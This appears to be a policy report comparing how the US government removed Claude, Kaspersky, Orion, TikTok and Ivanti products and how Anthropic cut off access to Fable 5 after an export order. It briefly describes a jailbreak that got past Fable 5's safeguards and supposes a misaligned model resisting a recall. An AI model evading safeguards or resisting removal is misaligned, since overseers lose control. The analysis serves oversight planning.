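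The closest thing to a public announcement that the work was finished came from Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, a software contractor. He told CBS on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that it was now using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and some with public weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Palantir had built Claude into Maven, a system it sells to the military, so Sankar was in a position to know about that product, but he also had a commercial reason to say that the change had gone smoothly. His remark doesn't establish whether the Air Force laboratory's contractors, or anyone else's, had finished by 29 September.

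### Finding Claude in contractors' software

Hegseth's first announcement went well beyond removing Claude from military systems and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". A weapons manufacturer, for example, would have been barred from using Claude even in its marketing department. Goodwin concluded that neither law allowed this ban. The Pentagon later narrowed it to work on defence contracts.

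Some companies acted before they knew what the rule was. Within days, Alexander Harstrick, an investor at J2 Ventures, told CNBC that ten of his firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Start-ups that depend on a few large military contracts have good reason to interpret an unclear ban strictly. They are also small enough to ask every employee what they use.

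A large contractor faces a harder search. It can easily close its employees' Claude accounts, but it may also buy software from companies that use Claude, and those companies may have bought Claude from someone else. The research laboratory told contractors to look for Anthropic's products and services anywhere in their systems. Breaking Defense pointed out that users often can't see that an application relies on Claude, because software companies often work through partners and subcontractors.

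The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude through two other companies. Its cybersecurity centre reviewed possible attacks with a tool from Andesite AI, which sent queries to Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service that offers models from several developers. The department had recorded all of this in its AI inventory, but another customer might have listed only "Andesite" or "Amazon". Palantir and Google Cloud also resold Claude.

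As with cloud copies of DeepSeek, network monitoring would not have helped much, since the traffic goes to Amazon. A supplier can also change the model behind a product without changing anything the customer sees, so a list that was accurate in March could be wrong by July. In practice, the contractor has to ask each supplier, and each supplier has to ask its own suppliers. Once they find a connection, someone must remove and replace it, which Scientific American describes as going "piece by piece".

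Contractors reported their own results to the laboratory through an online form. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, said companies at every level would have to determine how much they relied on Anthropic, search their supply chains and attest that they had complied, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive*. As with Kaspersky code in 2018, a company whose supplier had never told it what was in a product could honestly attest that it had found nothing.

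The orders to stop using Claude raised the question of whether software that Claude had helped write also had to be removed, which the Kaspersky ban never did. Military and civilian programmers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Circlo's (2026) summary of a Reuters report, Palantir used it to build Maven and would have to rebuild parts of the system with another model. If those parts sent requests to Claude while running, they would have stopped working without it, but code that Claude had only helped write would have kept running. The laboratory's notice covered products and services "provided by Anthropic", which probably doesn't include a program that a contractor's engineer wrote with Claude's help in 2025. The DeepSeek order's phrase "developed using" might have covered such a program, but few companies could identify which model had written which lines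 of their code.

### Officials who hoped for a settlement

Many people in the Pentagon did not want to give Claude up. Reuters interviewed staff, former officials and contractors, and reported that some military users were "dragging their feet" while others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute was over (Air Force Times, 19 March 2026). One contractor said career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI.

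According to Circlo's summary of the same report, the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, expecting the government and Anthropic to reach a deal before the six months ran out. Some contractors were "slow-rolling" the change and using Claude to set up new work processes while they still could. Because these people spoke anonymously, it is impossible to tell how common this was or whether it delayed the removal.

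Delaying removal in the hope that the order would be reversed wasn't foolish in March. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all reportedly pressing the Pentagon to drop the designation, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. A civilian agency that stalled for five weeks could have kept Claude and avoided switching twice, but the same delay failed in the Pentagon.

A removal order is much harder to carry out when the people who must obey it think the product is good and the reason for removing it is political. Reuters' sources thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and nobody had told them it was harmful. By contrast, the network staff who had to switch off Orion had good reason to fear leaving it running.

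Some officials kept using Claude outside work. One who had access to the Pentagon's own AI site told Vincent in September that they paid for Claude themselves and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official did not say whether this involved government business. The order did not stop federal employees from having personal accounts, and an agency that checked only its own network would not detect those accounts.

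### The rulings of August and September

Lin's March injunction left open whether the Pentagon could keep using its second designation. Hours after she issued the injunction, Michael posted that the designation was "in full force and effect" under section 4713, which he said was outside her jurisdiction. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense that some lawyers shared Michael's view, but that the injunction could also be read to stop the Pentagon from enforcing section 4713.

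Contractors therefore spent the spring and summer removing a product under an order that a court might overturn. Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency suspension of the remaining designation. The removal continued, and Michael said in September that the court had not blocked the designation.

On 27 August, the day of Hegseth's original deadline, Lin issued her final ruling and permanently blocked the measures in her case. Her two main grounds were that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and that it had not given the company a fair chance to respond first, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that she again left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

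The ruling did not end the standoff, contrary to a Reuters report. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by the department or its contractors, was a national security risk that the law covered. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, which Lin had accepted. It took seriously Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*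 (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the two rulings are compatible because they concern different legal powers. Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide instruction, while the D.C. Circuit's allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court to review the decision.

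The appeals court ruled four days before the Pentagon's final deadline, after most of the classified work had moved to other models. A ruling for Anthropic would have lifted the designation, but it could hardly have restored Claude to systems that engineers had spent the summer rebuilding.

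## Did classified national security systems follow the same path?

Mostly they did not. Different officials control classified systems, and they acted earlier than civilian agencies against Kaspersky and much later against Claude. In November 2017 the Pentagon told Congress that it had found no Kaspersky products on its systems, a month before civilian agencies had to start removing theirs. In 2026 several civilian departments cut off Claude within days, but the military took about seven months to move its classified work to other models. No public audit appears to cover the removal of any of these products from classified systems, so outsiders depend on officials, suppliers and anonymous sources.

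### Who can order a removal

Homeland Security's directives do not apply to national security systems. The secretary of defense can order a product removed from military systems, and the director of national intelligence can do the same for the intelligence agencies. But civilian departments also own some national security systems, so the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) serves as "National Manager" for all national security systems across the government.

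In January 2022 the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) gave the NSA director powers modelled on Homeland Security's. The director could issue an emergency directive ordering an agency to take "any lawful action" on a system that faced a substantial threat, even one run by a contractor. For less urgent risks, the director could issue a binding operational directive in coordination with the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence.

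NSM-8 also required Homeland Security and the NSA director to share their directives with each other immediately and decide whether to adopt them. Within seven days they had to give the president's national security adviser their decision, their reasons and a timeline. An order against a product on civilian networks still didn't apply automatically to classified ones, but the NSA director had to decide whether to adopt it.

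President Trump rescinded NSM-8 in mid-2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*. The NSA director can still issue emergency directives. The Committee on National Security Systems, whose four members represent the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence, the White House budget office and the NSA, now issues other binding directives. CISA's director can only recommend an adviser to the committee. The new memorandum does not appear to contain the seven-day rule, so if CISA ordered civilian agencies to drop a dangerous AI model, the officials in charge of classified systems would have no deadline to respond.

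It isn't always clear whether a system counts as a national security system. Each agency identifies its own, and NSPM-12 sets up a working group to "deconflict" civilian agencies' lists, which suggests that some lists are inconsistent. A system might get no removal order if civilian and national security authorities each believed the other was responsible for it.

Agencies must also update their inventories of national security systems every year, but the inventories need only include a count of systems, both national security and other. An official with every inventory might know how many classified systems the government had without knowing which of them ran a particular model.

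All these directives require a known or suspected threat to information security, so they were a poor fit for the dispute over Claude, which was about contract terms. The administration relied instead on Trump's instruction and the supply-chain designations. On 5 June 2026 it added a power based on a supplier's behaviour. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against its AI policies.

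One of those policies requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The White House issued the policy three months after the break with Anthropic, probably with that dispute in mind.

NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which a misaligned model presumably would not be. But the power to end contracts depends on a company's pattern of conduct. If a developer found a dangerous fault in its model and reported it the same day, its conduct would give the government no grounds to use that power, even though the model needed to come off classified networks quickly.

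### The Acronis order

Supply-chain exclusion orders also depend on who controls the system. Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence decide separately. Each can adopt, change or reject the council's recommendation, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). The council does not publish its recommendations, so the public can't tell whether it made the same one to all three.

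The 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss software company, covered intelligence systems and gave no reasons. It referred readers to a dashboard on a classified network for more information, so a software company without access to that network learned only that Acronis was banned.

Law firms differ on when the order became public. Mayer Brown says it appeared in the government's contracting database on 15 September 2025, while Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025) dates the order itself to 18 September. By either date, it had been in effect for more than two months.

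The General Services Administration then removed Acronis from its online store, where civilian agencies also shop. An order limited to intelligence systems therefore made the product harder for civilian agencies to buy, though those that already had copies did not have to remove them. Homeland Security's DeepSeek order, by contrast, left out national security systems.

Mayer Brown also notes that the standard contract clause provides no compensation when an order issued after the contract award raises a contractor's costs. The contractor can ask for more money under a different clause but may not get it. That gives contractors little reason to search harder than the rules require.

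### Kaspersky, Orion and TikTok on military networks

The Pentagon acted against Kaspersky before Homeland Security did. Essye Miller, the Pentagon's deputy chief information officer for cybersecurity, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology at its November 2017 hearing that the civilian directive did not legally apply to national security systems or certain other military systems, but that the Pentagon had carried out its intent. The command that defended the Pentagon's networks had issued its own order on 3 August, 41 days before the civilian one. A search then found none of the listed Kaspersky products.

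The Pentagon had little to remove because it had never made Kaspersky part of its standard protection. It had department-wide licences for two rivals, McAfee and Symantec, and Kaspersky was not on its list of approved products. Miller said intelligence about the threat had led the department to decide against Kaspersky. She thought the decision had been made a couple of years earlier, while Lamar Smith, the committee's chairman, believed it was in 2012.

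Miller did not know whether the Pentagon had shared its concerns with other agencies. But the Pentagon could act on secret evidence years before civilian agencies received a public order. When the problem with a foreign product is classified, the classified side of the government can act sooner.

Miller said that the Pentagon had found nothing, but she also said that the search stayed "within the bounds of the directive requirements", and the directive did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. The traffic that Expanse detected in 2019 between two US military networks and Kaspersky's servers could have come from such code.

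Military contractors were further behind. Miller said the Defense Security Service, which oversaw contractors' handling of classified information, had told them to remove Kaspersky, especially from classified systems. For unclassified systems, the Pentagon was still working with suppliers under an existing contract clause. She did not say how many contractors had finished. Congress's wider ban, section 1634, later covered every part of the government, including the military.

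We can say much less about Orion. Neither CISA's order nor its 72-hour figure covered military or classified networks, and the White House did not issue NSM-8 until 13 months later. Military and intelligence leaders therefore had to give their own instructions.

Contract records show that parts of the military bought Orion, but not how many copies they were running, whether those copies were on classified networks, or when staff switched them off. The shared threat is not enough evidence that the military matched the civilian timetable.

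The Ivanti orders of 2024 are a better guide to how the military removes a product quickly. The military's network command issued its order before CISA did, but one organisation finished late because it overlooked devices that its inventory listed under another manufacturer's name.

The TikTok removal order was the exception to the separate treatment of classified systems, because the budget office's memo set the same deadlines for the military and intelligence agencies as for other agencies. But intelligence agencies didn't have to report exceptions for much of their work, so the budget office knew less about compliance on classified systems.

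With DeepSeek, the intelligence side again acted first, by seven months. Like Kaspersky, DeepSeek was a foreign product that the security services had good reason to distrust and could easily do without. Claude, by contrast, was American, and the military depended on it.

### Why Claude left classified networks last

Officials expected the removal to be slow before they ordered it. In mid-February 2026, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were still negotiating, a senior administration official told Axios that if the Pentagon cut ties with the company, "there'll have to be an orderly replacement". Civilian employees who lost Claude could often switch to another chatbot the same afternoon, but the Pentagon had relied on Claude alone on its classified networks, as its negotiator, Emil Michael, later acknowledged.

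That dependence was less than a year old. The military used AI tools to help choose targets, plan operations and analyse information, according to the radio station WDEZ, citing Reuters. Officials familiar with Claude told Reuters that it had become very popular. By the time of the order, the military and its suppliers had built Claude into many national security platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

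Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American. But engineers still had to install the models, connect them to the software that had relied on Claude, and check that they did the job well enough.

The military kept using Claude in combat. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cited a CBS News report that the Pentagon had used Claude in operations against Iran after Trump's order. The article appeared on 5 March, six days after the order. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, confirmed that Anthropic's products were still in use there.

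Continued military use of the model was consistent with the six-month phase-out, although headlines about a banned model at war made it look like defiance. Anthropic didn't want a sudden stop either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted to avoid depriving troops of "important tools in the middle of major combat operations", Michigan Public reported. He had been discussing a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon in case they could not agree.

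On 8 June, 101 days after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By then HHS had removed Claude and brought it back.

The White House seems to have recognised that new models were reaching these networks too slowly. Three days before that article, it issued NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. The aim was to close the gap between the AI available to the public and that available to national security staff. The 120 days ended on 3 October, by which time the Pentagon was supposed to have finished removing Claude.

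Having several approved models would make the next removal easier, as it did for the State Department's chatbot. It would also add suppliers and connections to track, but the benefit is probably worth the extra work.

### When Maven stopped using Claude

Maven, which Palantir runs for the military, sorts and analyses intelligence data. It was the best-known classified system that used Claude, so the date it stopped using it is a useful measure of the whole removal. Officials and news reports leave that date uncertain.

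On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "all of the Maven Smart Systems or Palantir work" had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent. He said that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, military users and contractors had told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives. The rival models may have improved over those six months, but Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, so he was not a neutral judge of how well the switch had gone.

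Michael also said that about 90% of the move was complete, but he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or the amount of work that the models did. If he was counting work, Maven alone might account for most of the 90%, and the last 10% could be spread across many small systems. In earlier removals, small, scattered copies took the longest to find.

The BBC reported on 5 October, 220 days after the order, that the removal was over. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), Prensa Libre's Spanish republication of the story, explained in summary that the Defense Department had used Claude through Maven but had "now" had to move to other models. That wording suggests a recent change, which fits awkwardly with Michael's claim that Maven had switched months earlier, but it might just describe the removal as a whole.

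The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but ran late because Claude was inside several systems, according to another account of the BBC's report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The article gives the delay as about two months, but the BBC's story ran only five weeks after the end of August.

In April, the Pentagon reset its deadline to late September. No one could have known then how the engineers' work would go over the summer, so the difficulty of separating Claude from other software can't be the whole explanation for the delay. But it may explain why the military needed nearly all of the extra time.

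The two accounts of Maven could both be accurate if "transitioned" meant that other models had become the normal choice while Claude remained available for some tasks. Something like this happened on the Food and Drug Administration's Elsa platform. But nobody outside the government can check, because neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published when each of Maven's components stopped using Claude.

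### The NSA and Mythos 5

At least one agency was using a newer Anthropic model well into the phase-out. On 23 June, almost four months after Trump's order, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Anthropic had released this model after the order, so the NSA had adopted a new product from a supplier that the government had told it to drop.

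The NSA was using the model to find weaknesses in software, according to a New York Times report that the Baton Rouge Post's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool* summarises. The Post's article is a reprint from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which is not a neutral source on this story. Finding software weaknesses is central to the NSA's work, both to protect American systems and to get into foreign ones, so the agency would have had a strong reason to want the best model available.

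The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the Pentagon's order presumably covered it. The agency may have had an exception, or it may have treated the phase-out period as permission to use any Anthropic product until the deadline. No official has publicly confirmed either explanation.

The removal order does not seem to have caused the loss of access in June. The summary of the New York Times report links the loss to export restrictions that the administration had placed on Anthropic earlier that month. A second version of DiMolfetta's story, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), also connects it to White House action. If that is right, the export restrictions ended some of the NSA's use of Anthropic's technology before the removal order did.

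Only "parts of" the NSA were reported to have lost Mythos 5, so some staff may have kept access. The loss also doesn't show whether the agency still had older Claude models. The BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, which should in principle include the NSA, but the published accounts do not name the agency.

### What outsiders can check

GAO and inspectors general have published some evidence about whether removal orders worked at civilian agencies. For classified systems, the public evidence is mostly statements by people with an interest in the outcome, such as Michael and Palantir's technology chief. Anonymous sources can correct official accounts, but readers can't judge how much of the system any one source could see.

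Even Congress gets limited answers in public. At the 2017 hearing, a congressman asked Miller about ArcSight, a security program whose maker had reportedly let a Russian defence agency examine its source code. She told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the Pentagon used ArcSight mainly in its intelligence community, but she couldn't discuss the details. Committees can ask for classified briefings, so some members of Congress may know far more about these removals than the public does.

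The 2026 memorandums create more oversight inside the government. Under NSPM-12, the NSA director must assess the security of national security systems across the government, and the budget office oversees compliance with the committee's directives by civilian agencies outside the intelligence community. These arrangements could provide real checks on agencies' reports, but they do not require anyone to publish the results.

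Exceptions may be just as hard to see. NSPM-11 allows agency heads to keep a supplier for up to a year when they would otherwise have to end its contract, for reasons that include urgent operations and testing. They must report each exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, but they do not have to tell the public. The White House was also due to issue a classified annex within 90 days. If the Pentagon or an intelligence agency granted such an exception for Anthropic, a public announcement that the removal was complete might be true only of other agencies.

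An inspector general could still examine how the military removed Claude. The Pentagon's inspector general published an audit of the Ivanti orders about 15 months after the last order. At the same pace, an audit of Claude's removal would appear around the end of 2027. Its public version might omit the names of any organisations that missed the deadline, as the public version of the Ivanti audit did.

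## How does an order to users compare with the vendor cutting off its product?

A vendor can cut off a hosted AI model much faster than agencies can remove one. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers within five hours of receiving a government order. Software on the customer's own machine is harder to cut off. When the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in 2024, installed copies could keep running, and Kaspersky had to send an update to delete them.

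### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a White House call about something else.

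Accounts of the next morning differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the administration called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Either way, Anthropic did not take the models down when the government first asked.

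At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, access to either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter was an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export rule on one company immediately, without public consultation.

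Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The best evidence of the timing is in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* by Willison (2026), a software developer who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 p.m. and refused at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived and almost nine hours after the reported call. Switching off Willison's access took about a minute at most, so talks and preparation probably took up much of the delay. Axios's source said company officials were still arguing their case after learning that the government would impose the controls.

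Anthropic also needed other companies to act. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces a notice, issued at 9:26 p.m., in which Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 the same day in every version of its programming assistant, Copilot. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services also lost the model. Still, Anthropic had to coordinate with only a few companies, whereas the February order to stop using Claude required agencies and contractors to search their own systems.

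### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate worry was Amazon's jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

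Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow problem. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

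Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same things. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion.

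On the public evidence, Anthropic seems to have been right about this jailbreak. The government's wider concern was more reasonable, because Anthropic itself had called the underlying model too dangerous to release without safeguards and admitted that no safeguards were perfect.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely did not count as exporting it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none needed to. These doubts did not delay the shut-off, because Anthropic obeyed the order while disputing it.

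### What stayed in use

Anthropic's other models kept working, and Willison received an error message with instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8. For most customers, the shut-off therefore meant going back to the model they had used the week before.

Some organisations also kept Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations, including the US government. Network-equipment maker Cisco and industrial security company Dragos confirmed they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which had been invited to join Glasswing, learned it would not get access. It wasn't clear how Anthropic was deciding who could keep the older model.

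Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported in mid-June that CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, had gained full access to Mythos Preview only about a week earlier. Headlines that "Mythos" was gone were therefore misleading, because CISA was just starting to use one version of it.

The best-documented case of a government agency losing access is the NSA's partial loss of Mythos 5. DiMolfetta reported that some analysts learned of it on a Friday, apparently 19 June, a week after Anthropic's shut-off. They may have kept the model longer than other customers, or the notice may have reached them late. The NSA seems to have lost access because of an order aimed at foreigners, although it employs only US citizens.

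Other agencies probably lost little, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and they had little time to build on it. But there is no public list of the agencies that were using either model.

There is no public evidence that outside customers kept using Fable 5 after that Friday night, but Willison's test covers only one account, and outsiders had no similar way to check Mythos 5. The shut-off didn't destroy the model, because Anthropic still had the weights. It almost certainly kept running Fable 5 internally, since it trained and tested new safeguards for the model during the suspension.

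### How access returned

The first users regained access after two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reported that about 100 US organisations were on the list, and Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* reported that they included government agencies.

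Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a Classmethod developer's successful test of the model on Amazon's cloud service that same day.

The model came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

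It isn't clear which of these steps persuaded Lutnick. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody had explained how Anthropic had met the concern about foreign nationals, who could now use Fable 5 again. CISA had published detailed conditions for reconnecting Orion, so agencies could work out what they had to do, whereas Anthropic's customers could only wait for the two sides to reach an agreement.

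### The 2024 ban on Kaspersky sales and updates

The Commerce Department had acted directly against a vendor two years earlier, on 20 June 2024, when it banned Kaspersky from providing antivirus and cybersecurity products in the United States or to Americans elsewhere. Unlike the 2017 directive, this ban covered sales to private companies and home users.

The Commerce Department's order against Kaspersky took almost three years. The Justice Department referred the case in August 2021, and Commerce subpoenaed Kaspersky in May 2022 and sent it a provisional decision in October 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024). Kaspersky then proposed changes to its US operations, but Commerce rejected them because staff in Russia would still have had access to the software. Anthropic, by contrast, received its order the day after Jassy's call.

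The ban took effect in stages. Kaspersky was barred from signing new agreements from 20 July (Thompson Hine, *BIS Prohibition on Kaspersky Products*, 2024), but it could keep updating existing customers' software until midnight at the start of 29 September. That gave customers 101 days' notice to find another product. The department did not order them to stop using Kaspersky and set no penalty for keeping it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024).

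An installed antivirus program can still scan files after its updates stop, but it gets steadily worse at recognising new threats. Stopping Kaspersky's updates would therefore leave the owners of remaining copies less protected, but it would also close the route by which Russia might have sent malicious code to American computers, provided that Kaspersky obeyed.

Kaspersky then went further than the ban required. On 19 September, ten days before the deadline, its software began deleting itself from US computers and installing UltraAV, an antivirus program from the American company Pango Group. SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* reported that the switch affected nearly one million machines.

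Many customers were alarmed to find UltraAV on their computers. TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban* reports that they had no chance to accept or decline it, although Kaspersky had supposedly emailed them weeks earlier. The department had warned that Kaspersky could use its access to install malicious software on Americans' computers. There is no sign that UltraAV was malicious, but the switch showed how much control Kaspersky had over its customers' computers.

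That control also let Kaspersky delete installed copies quickly, because they regularly contacted its servers for updates. A copy that was offline, or part of another company's firewall, might have missed the instruction to delete, and after 29 September Kaspersky could no longer lawfully send updates to it. This may help explain why Bitsight still found Kaspersky products at government agencies in late 2024.

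### Why a shut-off is fast and where it fails

A developer that hosts its own model only has to refuse users' requests and ask its cloud partners to do the same, whereas an agency removing software has to search for copies. The shut-off also affects people who don't know they are using the model, because a supplier's product that sends requests to it will get an error.

A vendor can cut off a single customer in the same way. Weeks before the June order, the government asked Anthropic to end one foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly.

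A shut-off is also easier to verify than a removal, because any Fable 5 customer could check by sending the model a message, as Willison did. But an error on one account is weak evidence that the vendor has no private arrangements with other customers.

The main drawback of a vendor cutoff for users is that they have no time to prepare. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools that called the two models and to ask whether their suppliers still sent requests to those models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Agencies under a removal order can do this work before they switch anything off, but Anthropic's customers had to do it after the cutoff, possibly with broken software. If a tool automatically switched to another model, its owner might not have noticed.

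The June shut-off caused limited disruption because the models were new and Opus 4.8 was still available. It is weak evidence of the harm from suddenly losing a model that people had relied on for a year. The phase-out period in the February order had spared the military that kind of sudden loss.

A shut-off also depends on the vendor's cooperation, or on the government's power to compel it. Anthropic resisted the government's informal request but obeyed a legal order backed by criminal penalties. It is an American company and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so defying the order would have harmed it badly. Kaspersky was leaving the market and had less to lose, but it cooperated anyway. A foreign developer with no US staff or assets could ignore such an order, and the government would then have to block its service or tell users to stop using it.

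Even a willing vendor can do little about a copy that does not depend on the vendor to run. If DeepSeek closed its app and website, an agency's own copy of the published weights would keep working, and DeepSeek could not delete that copy the way Kaspersky deleted its antivirus program.

A customer can also deliberately limit the vendor's control. A week before Lutnick's letter, the White House adopted a policy against letting suppliers disable military AI systems. The policy protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation. But if the military achieves this by running its own copy of a model, only the military can switch that copy off.

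## How much of this record carries over to recalling a misaligned AI model?

A recall as quick as the fastest of these cases could end most use of a hosted AI model within a day. Removing copies on closed networks and models inside contractors' products would probably take much longer, since removing Claude took the Pentagon about seven months. None of these cases involved a product that might itself resist removal.

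| Case | Instrument | Reason | Time allowed | Time taken | Best completeness figure | Proof | Classified systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, 2017 | Binding operational directive | Fear of Russian spying | 90 days to begin, no deadline to finish | 208 days until every agency had reported | All agencies, but no count of machines | Self-reports | Pentagon gave its own order 41 days earlier and reported finding none |
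| Orion, 2020 | Emergency directive | Attack under way | Less than a day | 72 hours | 100% of agencies that reported a tampered version | Self-reports | Not covered, and no public record |
| TikTok, 2023 | Act of Congress and budget office memo | Fear of Chinese access to data | 30 days for devices | Unfinished at the IRS over four months after the deadline | More than 2,800 IRS phones could still open the website | Audit of one agency | Same deadlines, but some exceptions went unreported |
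| Ivanti, 2024 | Emergency directive | Attack under way | About two days | Unknown | None | Self-reports, and a later audit of five military organisations | Military gave its own orders, starting earlier |
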